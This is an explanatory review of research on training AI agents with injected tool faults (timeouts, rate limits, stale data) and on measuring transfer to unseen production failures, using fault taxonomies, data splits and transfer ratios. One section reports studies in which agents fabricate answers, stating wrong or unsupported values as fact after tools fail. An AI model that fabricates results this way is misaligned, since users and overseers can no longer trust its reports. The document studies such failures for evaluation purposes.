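# Measuring whether training on injected faults prepares AI agents for unseen production failures

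## What does transfer from injected faults to production failures mean?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, send a message or charge a card. Sometimes these tools fail because a server times out, a provider limits how often a customer may call them, or a database returns old records. Some developers now deliberately make tools fail during training, hoping that agents will cope better with accidental failures later. It is hard to measure whether this works because most published tests also rely on failures that an experimenter planted.

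### A booking that goes wrong three times

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) includes travel tasks that use four tools for searching flights, holding a seat, confirming a booking and fetching the itinerary. A user might ask an agent with these tools for a direct flight to Oslo on Friday for under €150.

The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the search terms. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model rereads in full before its next step. The recorded sequence of the agent's observations and actions on one task is called a trajectory. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that a tool failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation.

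Suppose the first search times out. The agent searches again and gets a rate-limit error (HTTP status 429, "too many requests"). It waits, tries a third time and gets a list of fares, the cheapest at €140. That price is a day old, and the seat now costs €210. The timeout and the rate limit are loud faults because each comes with an error message or status code. The outdated price is a silent fault because the result looks normal even though it is wrong.

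Each fault calls for a different response. Repeating a search is harmless, so the agent should retry after the timeout, and pause before retrying after the rate limit. If the booking confirmation times out, however, the purchase may have gone through, as Woo and colleagues warn, and a second attempt could buy a second ticket. With the outdated price, the agent has to check the fare again before it pays, though nothing in the result prompts it to.

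Off-the-shelf models often mishandle even the easy case. Woo and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, and five of them repeated the call after a temporary error at most 37% of the time. Silent faults are harder to notice. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran six models through 1,920 trials. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. Even 58.8% overstates how well they detect wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing had gone wrong.

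### How faults enter training

Fault injection means deliberately making a tool, its output or its description go wrong at a chosen point. Usually a thin layer of software between the agent and the tool injects the fault. On each call, Gupta's version randomly returns the real result, an error message or an altered copy of the result. A layer like this around the flight search could produce all three of the booking agent's problems.

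A single timeout, in one task, at one step, with one wording, is a fault instance. Timeouts in general are a fault type, and a group of related types, such as all errors that arise while a tool runs, is a fault family. (Where to draw those lines is a question of its own.)

Faults can enter training in two ways. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns by imitating written examples rather than from its own attempts. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) injected failures into recorded trajectories, cut each one off at the point of failure and had GPT-5 write a continuation that recovers. This produced more than 50,000 examples, and the training objective puts extra weight on the words of the recovery steps. An example for the booking agent would contain the timeout, a line of diagnosis and a second search.

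In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment that sometimes fails, and training uses a score for the outcome to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had the model attempt each task 64 times, with faults in at most half of the attempts. Their tool faults were errors, truncated results, misleading results and padding, and they also simulated vague or inconsistent users. When the success rate with faults came within five percentage points of the rate without them, they made the faults harder and more frequent. Nobody writes out the right recovery, so the model learns whatever the environment rewards. If a retry always works in training, the model will probably learn to retry constantly.

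The routes can be combined. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a model on recoveries that a program has checked, then continues with reinforcement learning in which some tool results fail.

### Two distributions of failure

Any set-up that injects faults during training fixes a training fault distribution, P, which describes how often each type of fault occurs, in which tasks, at which steps, in what words and for how long. Developers choose P and can read it from their own code. Failures in real use follow a production failure distribution, Q. A draw from Q is a task in which something failed without anyone planting the fault. Q is specific to a deployment and drifts as services change. It can be observed only through what the operator records, and the operator may record nothing when a fault is silent.

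P can differ from Q even when developers start from observed failures. Dong and colleagues logged 177,700 tool results on nine public benchmarks, found 24,510 errors and sorted them into eight families. They then injected the families in equal shares so that rare ones would appear often enough for the model to learn from them. This is a sensible way to train, but it deliberately makes P differ from the observed frequencies, which themselves came from benchmarks rather than production. Those logs also probably wouldn't have recorded an outdated price as an error.

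Another difference is that a production failure may make the task unsolvable. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds faults to existing agent tests, but only faults that leave the task solvable, so that failures can be blamed on the agent. Dong and colleagues likewise keep a faulty task only if there is a way to recover. In production, the airline's system may be down all day, and the agent should then stop and tell the user. It has little reason to learn this if every fault in its training had a way around it.

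Let S(M, x) be the probability that model M completes its task in situation x. Let F be the model trained with faults and C the clean-trained control, a model with the same starting point, method and training budget but no faults. The quantity of interest is the expected gain over the control on production failures:

G(Q) = E[ S(F, x) − S(C, x) ], with x drawn from Q.

The control is there because almost any extra practice with tools helps when tools fail. The Chinese company Meituan published a clear case in its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). On a faulty version of VitaBench, a benchmark of delivery, in-store and travel tasks, the starting model scored 6.3 and the model trained with faults scored 20.5. That looks like a gain of 14.2 points. But the same training without faults already brought the score to 13.3, so the faults account for 7.2 points. Some of those may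 come from practice with difficult users, because Meituan injected both kinds of trouble. (How to build control arms and how many runs they need belong with study design.)

Most experiments measure something close to G(P). Splitting the gain by fault type shows why that does not determine G(Q). The overall gain is the sum, over types, of each type's share multiplied by the average gain on that type. In the invented numbers below, training with faults helps on loud faults and slightly hurts on silent ones, perhaps because the agent has learned to trust anything that arrives without an error message.

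| Fault type | Gain over control (points) | Share in P | Share in Q, service A | Share in Q, service B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | +20 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Rate limit | +10 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Outdated price | −5 | 0% | 70% | 85% |
| Overall gain | | +15 | +1.5 | −1.75 |

The developer measures +15 in every case, but the training barely helps the agent on service A and makes it slightly worse on service B. The row that determines these outcomes has zero weight in P, so testing on P can't reveal its effect.

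Matching the shares would not be enough either. The table relies on the gain on timeouts being the same in both places, but an injected timeout may clear after one retry while a real one may last an hour. Without a further assumption that relates P to Q, a gain on P sets no lower limit on the gain on Q.

### Four levels of test

Tests of fault training differ in how far they move from P. Each level excludes one more unflattering explanation of a good score.

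| What the test uses | Example for the booking agent | What a pass rules out | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fault instances | The very search that timed out in training | The training had no effect | Recall of individual cases |
| New instances of trained types | A timeout at a later step, in other words | Recall of individual cases | Habits that fit only the trained types |
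| Withheld types | Outdated prices, after training on timeouts and rate limits alone | A gain confined to the trained types | Habits that fit only injected faults |
| Real production failures | Failures from the operator's own service | A gain that exists only under injection | No gain in another service, or next year |

Published tests do not always measure the level of transfer their descriptions suggest. Chen and colleagues evaluated their model on AgentNoiseBench, a benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers. Its tool faults are failed calls, incomplete results, wrong or misleading content and redundant text, which are nearly the same types the model had trained on. The result is good evidence about how the model handles new instances of those types, but weak evidence about how it handles less similar faults.

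Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, did withhold a whole family. They borrowed the idea of domain randomization from robotics, where engineers vary friction, textures and sensor noise in a simulator so that the real world is less likely to fall outside what the robot has practiced. Their 3-billion-parameter model trained on misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, and never on errors that arise while a tool runs. Those runtime errors nonetheless cost it 23.1 points of accuracy, against 31.5 for a clean-trained counterpart. So the gain reached beyond the trained types. It may still depend on the way the test injects faults: every runtime error struck the first call, and a correct call on the next turn earned full credit, so persistence always paid. (For withheld types, the transfer ratio expresses such a gain as a share of what direct training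 on the type would bring.)

The "generalization set" of Vuddanti and colleagues contains injected errors that are absent from their list of more than 55 example failures. Whether an unlisted error is a new type or a new instance of an old one depends on how one classifies errors.

An agent can pass the highest of the four levels and still fail a lower one. If nine in ten of a service's real failures are timeouts, an agent that has learned only to handle timeouts will do well in production there. That result is enough for the service's operator, but a researcher who wants to know whether the agent has a general skill would learn more from testing it on the withheld fault types.

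### Recovery, success and the robustness gap

Vuddanti and colleagues define recovery rate as the number of failures an agent recovers from divided by the number it encounters, and task success rate as the number of successful tasks divided by all tasks. An agent can recover from most faults and still fail its task. The booking agent recovered from two of its three faults, the timeout and the rate limit, but failed the task because it paid €210 for a seat it thought cost €140.

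The recovery rate depends on what counts as encountering a fault. In a comparison of fault types, Gupta counted only explicit error responses, and under that rule the booking agent has a perfect recovery rate. The number of faults encountered also varies with the agent's behavior, since more calls mean more chances of a fault. One of Gupta's agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and another from 35 of 52, on the same tasks at the same fault setting.

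Kraishan's definition is stricter and counts an agent as recovered only if it leaves the environment in the same state as its own run without a fault. This avoids blaming the fault for tasks the agent could never do. But two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate near 60% on this measure may mean the fault did no damage.

The robustness gap is accuracy on clean tasks minus accuracy on the same tasks with faults. It can shrink even when training makes the agent worse on both. For example, if an agent completes 80% of clean tasks and 50% of faulty ones before training, and 60% and 45% after, the gap halves from 30 points to 15.

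Real results show a similar pattern. Of the 21 models that Zhou and colleagues compared, the one with the smallest gap on runtime errors (17.4 points) also had the lowest clean accuracy, 51.8%. Qwen3-14B lost 25 points to the same errors, but its accuracy with them was still about 50%, compared with 34% for the model with the smallest gap.

The gap can also stay the same while the agent improves. On the retail tasks of Chen and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model began at 35.3% clean and 24.1% with faults. After training with faults, it reached 47.6% and 36.4%. The gap is 11.2 points both times, although success under faults rose by more than 12 points. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, prefer a ratio, accuracy under faults divided by clean accuracy, by which the same model improves from 0.68 to 0.76. But like the gap, the ratio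 can improve while the agent gets worse, as in the invented example, where it rises from 0.63 to 0.75.

Chen and colleagues' control, which was trained without faults, scored 46.5% on clean retail tasks and 31.8% on ones where tools and users misbehaved. Training with faults raised the score on the faulty tasks by 4.6 points and did not lower it on the clean ones.

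## How should faults be classified and withheld from training?

Whether an agent has handled a new type of fault depends on how the tester classifies faults. If timeouts and rate limits count as separate types, a developer can train an agent on timeouts, test it on rate limits and report success on a type it wasn't trained on, even though the agent may only have retried the failed call, as it learned to do after timeouts.

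### Ways of sorting faults

Zhou and colleagues sort faults by where they enter the agent's loop. In the booking example, a fault can enter through what the agent observes (the user misspells a city), the available actions (two tools share a name), the tool metadata (a description gives the wrong cost) or execution (the search times out). This classification is practical for whoever builds the training environment, because faults in the first three places are edits to text and can go straight into a fixed training set, whereas execution faults need software that intercepts calls while the agent runs.

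A fault's location is a poor guide to what the agent should do, though. The execution family of Zhou and colleagues contains timeouts, rate limits, rejected credentials, server errors, unreadable responses and responses in the wrong format. In their test, a second correct call solves all six, but in a real service an expired password would still be expired on the second call. Some faults also have no obvious location. Plausible but wrong data, which the benchmark does not yet include, falls across two of the categories.

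*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by mechanism instead. A component may be unavailable or slow, a request may go to the wrong place, or a response may contain bad data or a bad policy decision. Injected faults are easy to split this way because the experimenters' own code caused them, so the mechanism is always known. Production faults are much harder to label because the mechanism has to be inferred from logs. Given unlabeled records of faulty runs, DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, picked the correct type out of ten in 24.8% of cases.

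Two other properties matter more to the agent, namely whether the fault is reported and whether it goes away. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines them in ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has a clean version and four faulty ones, one for each combination, for a total of 2,000 cases. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, while a permanent one disables or corrupts the tool for the rest of the task. Explicit faults are reported, while implicit ones produce results with impossible, contradictory or irrelevant content, such as a negative stock count.

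An agent counts as having recovered if it retries after a transient fault, works around a permanent one, or stops when no workaround exists. The table gives average recovery rates for nine models that were told in their prompt that tools might fail.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81% (retry) | 38% (switch tools or stop) |
| Silent | 28% (notice, then retry) | 18% (notice, then switch or stop) |

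Recovery is 54 points lower for silent faults than for loud ones when the fault is transient, and 21 points lower when it is permanent. The gap is smaller for permanent faults partly because recovery from loud ones is already so poor that it can't drop as far.

These four cells are still coarse. An agent can tell that a negative stock count is wrong from the value alone, but the booking agent's day-old fare looks plausible. Learning to spot impossible values may not help an agent detect the outdated fare.

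The most direct approach is to sort faults by the response that works. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) does this for an orchestrator, the software that runs an agent's loop and decides what happens after an error. The orchestrator's responses include retrying, repairing the call, substituting another tool, fetching fresh data, replanning and stopping. A retry may clear a timeout but won't fix stale data.

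The orchestrator attempted 100 tasks with injected faults. With a single recovery attempt, it succeeded 94.0% of the time when it matched its response to the fault and 85.3% when it could only retry. In the main comparison, however, the retry-only version succeeded 94.5% of the time, so an agent that had learned only to retry would look robust on that benchmark.

The right response to a fault depends on the tool as well as the error. If a flight search times out, the agent should search again, but if a booking confirmation times out, it should first check whether the booking exists. Classifying faults by the response they require, rather than by name, therefore splits timeouts into at least two types.

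### How the type of fault changes the way agents fail

These distinctions matter mainly if different faults make agents fail in different ways. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, using RetryRealistic, an environment with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Four agents attempted 30 multi-step tasks under nine fault types, in 2,100 runs with a scheduled fault. Every task had an alternative route to the answer. Another model compared each final answer with the known result and graded it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure.

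Depending on the agent, 19% to 68% of the runs ended correctly and 6% to 26% ended in fabrication. The differences between fault types were about as large, as these five show:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
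| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Some of this could come from the tasks, since each task ran only under the fault types that suited it. Kaynar and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, which kept the tasks, the tool and the point of injection fixed and changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. The gap between partial data and refusal was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and none) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%), which often made up an answer whatever it received.

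They also tried a prompt that told agents never to invent a value. Fabrication after permission errors fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't detect the missing rows has no basis for applying the instruction. The average across all faults fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, which suggests a modest general improvement and obscures the prompt's failure on partial data.

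The loud-versus-quiet study by Kraishan separates noticing a fault from recovering from it. It uses 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well models call tools, and injects one fault into each faulty run. The loud faults were a timeout, which calls for trying again; a missing tool, which calls for finding another way; and a renamed parameter, which calls for rewriting the call. Agents noticed each of the three in 91% to 92% of trials, far more often than they noticed a silently corrupted value.

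The same faults fall into different groups when classified by how often agents recover. With a timeout, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value, agents reached the same state as a clean run in about 60% of trials, close to the 63.3% rate at which two clean runs match each other. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

So agents notice louder faults more often, while recovery seems to depend more on the response a fault requires. The evidence about recovery is weaker because it comes mainly from one fault. This measure also understates the severity of corrupted values, because an agent that gives the user a wrong number leaves the environment unchanged. Still, a test that withholds one loud fault and trains on the others will probably miss entirely that the agent has trouble noticing faults.

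### When is a withheld type new?

HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, gives each kind of error a number. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) lets a server that sends 429, the rate-limit code, state how long to wait. Code 503 means that the server is temporarily overloaded or under maintenance, and the cloud company Azion, quoting the HTTP standard RFC 9110, advises clients that receive it to retry after a delay. The first problem lies with the client's behavior and the second with the server, but the booking agent should respond to both by waiting and repeating the search. Zhu and colleagues list both codes as loud, transient errors.

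Suppose a developer trains an agent on 503 errors and withholds 429 errors. An agent that has learned to wait and retry after any error will pass. This is little more than a test on new instances, because it only checks whether the habit survives a change of error number and wording. The two errors can require different responses, for example if a service extends the block whenever a client retries too early, but the test must then include that behavior.

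The reverse case makes a better test. ToolMaze's permanent errors include code 402 with the message "Account Quota Exhausted" and code 451 with "Service Unavailable In Your Region". These look much like a rate limit (429) and a temporary outage (503), but waiting won't fix them. An agent trained only on 429 and 503 would probably keep retrying.

This suggests treating a withheld type as new if the simplest rule that handles the trained types fails on it. Such a rule consists of a warning sign and a response, and a type can be new in either part. An outdated price is new to an agent trained on loud faults because it produces no error message. An exhausted quota is new because the usual response doesn't work.

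Developers can check this before training by writing the rule as a short program, for example one that retries any call that returned an error, up to three times, and otherwise accepts the result. An ordinary model then does the tasks while the program makes the recovery decisions. If the two together recover from nearly all the withheld faults, the withheld type isn't new in any useful sense.

By this standard, the six execution errors of Zhou and colleagues are close to a single type, though this can change when a fault lasts longer. In a separate test, they made the timeout recur up to three times on retries, and the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained without faults fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

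The criterion depends on the choice of rule, and a more sophisticated rule will make fewer fault types count as new. A type can also be missing from the fault training but still be familiar to the model, whose original training text surely mentions exhausted quotas, for example. The clean-trained control helps account for this familiarity because it learned from the same original text.

### Splitting the data

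A random split is unsafe because injected faults come in batches. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 timeout examples from 20 templates, 50 from each, and sets a random fifth aside for testing. The chance that a given template is absent from the test set is about one in 70,000 (0.8 to the power of 50). Practically every test example then has close relatives in the training set. A sound split moves whole groups:

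1. Label every example with its task template, error template, tool, fault type, fault family and environment (the application or simulated service in which it runs).
2. Choose the label that the test is about, such as fault type, and group the examples by it. Keep all versions of the same underlying task on one side as well. Since every ToolMaze task has five versions, a random split of the 2,000 cases would put most tasks on both sides.
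3. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test. Developers use validation data to choose between saved versions of a model, so these data should contain only trained types. Picking the version that does best on a withheld type amounts to training on it.
4. Mask names, dates and numbers, compare the remaining text across the split, and delete near-duplicates from the training set.
5. Run the test faults and confirm that each one fires and changes something.
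6. Freeze the tasks, faults and scoring rules before training starts.

Step 4 requires comparing the wording of training tasks with that of test tasks, as well as checking that no example appears twice. Zhou and colleagues report that their training and evaluation sets share no example identifiers, which rules out exact reuse but not reworded copies. They also compared the wording of their 199 clean evaluation tasks with one another and found that only about 14 of the 19,701 pairs (0.07%) were very similar. That comparison was within the evaluation set, so it doesn't show whether evaluation tasks resemble training tasks.

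Step 5 matters because faults often misfire. In Kaynar and colleagues' baseline runs, the partial-data fault fired 307 times but changed nothing in 84 of them, for example because the result had only one row to begin with. If the same happens in a withheld test, more than a quarter of the cases labeled faulty are actually clean, and any difference between the trained model and its control shrinks accordingly. Kraishan excluded 226 of 1,920 trials because the fault never fired. Kraishan also set a good example for step 6 by choosing the 24 tasks from 312 eligible ones with a fixed random draw before the first trial.

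The choice of group determines what a good result means.

| Withheld group | Example for the booking agent | What a gain over the control shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | Timeouts in tasks absent from training | The agent did more than memorize cases |
| Template | Timeouts in another provider's wording | The gain does not depend on one wording |
| Tool | Timeouts in the hotel search, after training on the flight search | The gain is not tied to one tool |
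| Type | Exhausted quotas, after training on other loud errors | The gain extends to another mechanism |
| Family | All silent faults, after training on loud ones | The gain extends beyond a group of related types |
| Environment | Familiar faults in a banking application | The gain survives a change of application |

An experiment can pass one of these tests without addressing the others. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026; not the Gupta who wrote *ReliabilityBench*) gave agents recovery advice in the prompt and tested it on six related tasks that were not used in earlier trials of that advice. Agents reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs with the advice, compared with 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. Because the benchmark uses a single application, the code-management platform GitLab, this result is evidence about new tasks but not about new environments.

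If an evaluation withholds a fault type and an environment together, a failure could be due to either or both. Testing trained and withheld fault types in both the training environment and the withheld one separates these causes. If the agent also fails on trained types in the withheld environment, the unfamiliar application is at least part of the problem.

### The leave-one-family-out matrix and the transfer ratio

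A single withheld family may happen to be easy. Withholding each family in turn and testing every resulting model on every family addresses this. For K families, this takes K + 2 models: one without each family, one trained on all of them, and the clean-trained control. All should have the same amount of training, so extra examples from the other families replace the withheld ones. The figures in this invented example are success rates, and bold marks the families a model did not train on.

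| Training | Execution errors | Silent wrong data | Misleading tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained control | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| All three families | 70% | 50% | 38% |
| Without execution errors | **58%** | 49% | 37% |
| Without silent wrong data | 71% | **28%** | 38% |
| Without misleading descriptions | 69% | 51% | **37%** |

The transfer ratio expresses each bold figure as a share of what direct training achieves:

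T = (A_without − A_0) / (A_with − A_0)

Here A_0 is the control's accuracy on the withheld family, and A_without and A_with are the accuracies after fault training without and with that family. A ratio of 1 would mean that leaving the family out of training did not lower accuracy on it. For execution errors, T is (58 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.6, so training on the other families gives 60% of the gain from including execution errors. For silent wrong data, T is (28 − 30) / (50 − 30) = −0.1, because training on the other families leaves accuracy slightly below the control's.

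The ratio for misleading descriptions is (37 − 35) / (38 − 35), or 0.67, which is the highest of the three but also the least reliable. With 200 test tasks, each accuracy has a standard error of more than three points. If the control had scored 39% by chance, the ratio would be (37 − 39) / (38 − 39) = 2, which would look like very strong transfer even though both fault-trained models did worse than the control.

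The ratio becomes unstable when direct training gains little, either because the control already handles the family or because the training doesn't work. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the clean-trained model scored 49.5% on tasks with duplicate or redundant tools, and the main fault-trained model, which had practiced on such tasks, scored 49.6%, so a ratio for that family would be meaningless. It is safest to report all three accuracies and to calculate the ratio only when the direct gain is clearly larger than its margin of error.

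The same authors report figures that allow a more useful calculation. On misleading tool metadata, the clean-trained model scored 18.8%, a model trained on other faults scored 23.0%, and a model trained on those faults plus misleading metadata scored 30.3%. The gains over the clean-trained model were 4.2 and 11.5 points, so the transfer ratio is 4.2 / 11.5, or about 0.37. The 4.2-point gain has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.8 points. Even if the further 7.3 points from direct training were exact, the ratio could be from about 0.18 to 0.48. This range leaves out differences between training runs, because each score comes from one model. The clean-trained model was also a public model trained on 4,000 clean examples, while the two fault-trained models had 1,881 distinct examples each, repeated to reach a similar total.

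Calculating the ratio from robustness gaps can mislead because the gaps also shrink when clean accuracy falls. In the same experiment, the gap on misleading metadata was 45.0 points for the control, 38.8 for the model trained without the family and 34.5 for the model trained with it. The reductions are 6.2 and 10.5 points, a ratio of 0.59. Much of the difference from 0.37 arises because the model trained without the family was two points worse than the control on clean tasks.

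### Leaks

A careful split can still fail if information about the withheld faults reaches the model some other way.

The wording of errors is one such route. ToolMaze's loud faults, both transient and permanent, arrive as a status number, a message and a field called "error_type". A model trained on some of them could learn to look for that field and would then detect every withheld loud fault. Production services do not share one error format, so test faults should use different wording and layout from the training faults, ideally copied from other providers' documentation. Labels left behind by the injection software are a cruder version of the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues strip them from their records before any model tries to diagnose the fault.

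Another leak occurs when the same language model writes both the training and test faults, because models tend to repeat certain phrasings and mistakes. If a model creates wrong prices by moving the decimal point, an agent can learn to look for misplaced decimal points, and withholding a named fault family from training won't remove that pattern from the test. Using a different model for the test faults helps, and so does writing some by hand.

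A related problem arises when a model that writes a test is also tested on it. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the ToolMaze tasks, and these two models ranked highest overall of the nine tested. They may be the strongest models, but the study's design cannot rule out that writing the tasks gave them an advantage.

Recovery dictionaries, which pair faults with their remedies, are perhaps the easiest leak to overlook because they often sit outside the training data. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model to monitor the agent and correct it. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. However, the monitor's instructions included advice for each of the faults that the test injects: timeouts, locked databases, permission errors, missing files and partial data. The result is therefore a fair measure of how well the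 monitor handles known faults. Measuring how well it handles unknown ones would require deleting a fault family's entries from the instructions and testing on that family.

A general warning in the prompt can substantially improve how an agent handles faults, without any training. The warning prompt in ToolMaze tells agents to check that fields are present and values reasonable, and to stop if no tool can do the job. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on silent transient faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. Kraishan found no such effect from one added line asking two models to check each result, so the size of the effect varies a good deal with the prompt, the model and the task. The clean-trained control should therefore get the same prompt as the fault-trained models. The experimenter should also search that prompt, the training examples and any stored recovery examples for the withheld faults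 and their remedies.

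## Does training on some faults help with types that were withheld?

Training on some faults can help with withheld types, but the best evidence is one experiment on a small model, and the benefit was modest. Zhou and colleagues kept all execution errors out of training, and their model still scored about nine points higher on those errors than a control trained on clean data. Slightly more than half of that difference arose because the control got worse at handling those errors during its own training. Three other studies report larger improvements under faults, but most of their test faults resemble ones the models had trained on.

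### Training without execution errors

The experiment starts with 199 tasks from five public tests of tool use. In one task, a bank customer asks for an account balance and supplies an access token. The model has to pick the right tool from a short list and fill in the token, and a program checks the call. Zhou and colleagues applied 22 types of fault to these tasks wherever they fitted, which produced 3,522 faulty versions. Four types misspell or reword the text, six add duplicate or similar tools, six make the information about tools misleading, and six are execution errors.

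The training method, ToolRL-DR, used only the first 16 fault types. It started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a public model with 3 billion parameters. For each training request, the model wrote four answers. A program gave each answer up to one point for its format and up to three for the right tool and values, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. All 3,905 training examples contained a fault, and they came from different datasets than the test tasks. No tool ran during training, so the model never made a call, read the resulting error message and tried again.

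The control, a public model called ToolRL, had the same starting point and training method but saw only clean examples.

In the execution test, an error message replaces the result of the model's first call, and only its second turn is scored. With six errors and 199 tasks, each model faces 1,194 trials. The control failed 808 of them and the fault-trained model failed 702. These results correspond to the drop in the robustness gap from 31.5 to 23.1 points mentioned earlier, so training on other faults reduced the gap by about 27%.

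Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding. They left execution errors out of training so that any improvement on them would count as transfer. The design partly supports that claim, because a misspelled request and a server error have little in common, and the model can't have memorized error messages that its fault training did not contain.

### The untrained model was already fairly robust

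The size of the gain depends on what the fault-trained model is compared with. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had a gap of 23.7 points before any of this training, almost the same as the fault-trained model's 23.1. The gap also depends on clean accuracy, so the success rates are more informative.

| Error on the first call | Untrained | Clean-trained | Fault-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
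| Rate limit | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Rejected credentials | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Response in the wrong format | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |
| All six errors | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |
| No fault | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |

Clean training raised accuracy on clean tasks by 3 points but lowered it under execution errors by 4.8 points. Training with faults raised accuracy under execution errors by 4.1 points, 8.9 points better than the clean-trained control.

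The fault-trained model's gains are spread differently across the six errors depending on the comparison. It beats the control on all six, by 2.5 to 13.5 points. Compared with the untrained model, it gains nothing on rate limits and almost nothing on timeouts, and most of its improvement comes from server errors and responses in the wrong format.

The 4.1-point gain over the untrained model is also less certain than the 8.9-point gain over the clean-trained model, because Zhou and colleagues tested only the larger gain for statistical significance. The 4.1-point gain has a standard error of about two points, according to a rough calculation that treats all trials as independent, and it comes from a single training run.

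Two other models in the benchmark went through the same clean training, and both handled execution errors slightly worse afterward. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 36.8% to 32.5%, and a Llama model with 3 billion fell from 34.3% to 33.2%, even though training raised their clean accuracy by 13 and 11 points.

Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples did far more damage. A 3-billion-parameter model trained that way solved 59.8% of clean tasks but only about 2% of tasks with an execution error. An agent trained only to imitate successful calls apparently learns very little about what to do when a call fails.

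Training without injected faults doesn't always have this effect. MUA-RL, which trains agents in conversations with simulated users, improved performance on execution errors for models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but not for the one with 14 billion. Longer interactions may give a model some practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

The 8.9-point difference is useful to a developer who has already decided to train a model and must choose between clean and faulty examples. It is weaker evidence that practice with faults creates a skill the model lacked, because much of the benefit may come from preserving what the model could already do.

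Two other results suggest that the effect isn't very specific to faults. First, the gain on execution errors was larger than the gain on two of the three fault families the model had practiced. Accuracy with duplicate or similar tools barely changed. Accuracy on misspelled or reworded text rose by 1.6 points, but it had little room to improve because such changes lowered the control's accuracy by only 2 points. Second, Zhou and colleagues trained another model on examples that were about half clean and half faulty. It scored 42.6% under execution errors, slightly more than the model that saw only faulty examples. If practice with faults caused the transfer, one might expect twice as much practice to help more.

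### A habit of trying again

Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. When the balance request timed out, the clean-trained model told the customer there had been an issue and asked again for the token, which was already in the conversation. It should have repeated the call.

Each failure was either an omitted call, where the model wrote text without a usable tool call, or a wrong call, where it called the wrong tool or gave the wrong values. Omitted calls made up 47.0% of the control's failures and 34.2% of the fault-trained model's. Their number fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. The fault-trained model therefore gave up in about 140 fewer cases, which on balance produced 106 more successes and 34 more wrong calls. This fits the explanation well, since most of the additional attempts succeeded.

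It is less clear whether persistence is a recovery skill, because a correct second call earns full credit after every error, even rejected credentials.

In their recovery guide for PALADIN, Vuddanti and colleagues recommend the opposite when credentials are rejected. They say the agent should check the key and, if it is missing or invalid, stop and report the failure, since retrying is futile. So the same behavior would pass one test and fail the other. Of the 106 additional successes, 22 came from rejected credentials. Leaving that error out lowers the average gain only from 8.9 to 8.4 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on it.

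It does affect how to read other models' scores, though. Qwen3-8B solved 66.8% of tasks after a timeout, almost as many as without a fault, but only 3.5% after rejected credentials. That looks like a weakness on this benchmark, but the model may equally be retrying when retrying makes sense and stopping when it doesn't.

The tasks also end after one correct call, so a repeated call can never do harm, as a second booking would. The faults are short, and Zhou and colleagues report their test with recurring timeouts only for the clean-trained model. It is therefore unclear whether the fault-trained model would persist for longer or stop when it should.

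### Withholding misleading tool information

The execution result has no transfer ratio because nobody trained the same model on execution errors to measure the gain from direct practice. A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues makes that comparison for another fault family, misleading tool metadata.

In a typical case, the user asks for a cost-effective option, and the list contains a decoy with a name that suggests it is cheap but a description that gives a higher cost. A model that chooses by name picks the decoy. A model trained on misspellings, rewordings and extra tools gained 4.2 points over the control, compared with 11.5 points for direct practice on this family, so the transfer ratio is about 0.37.

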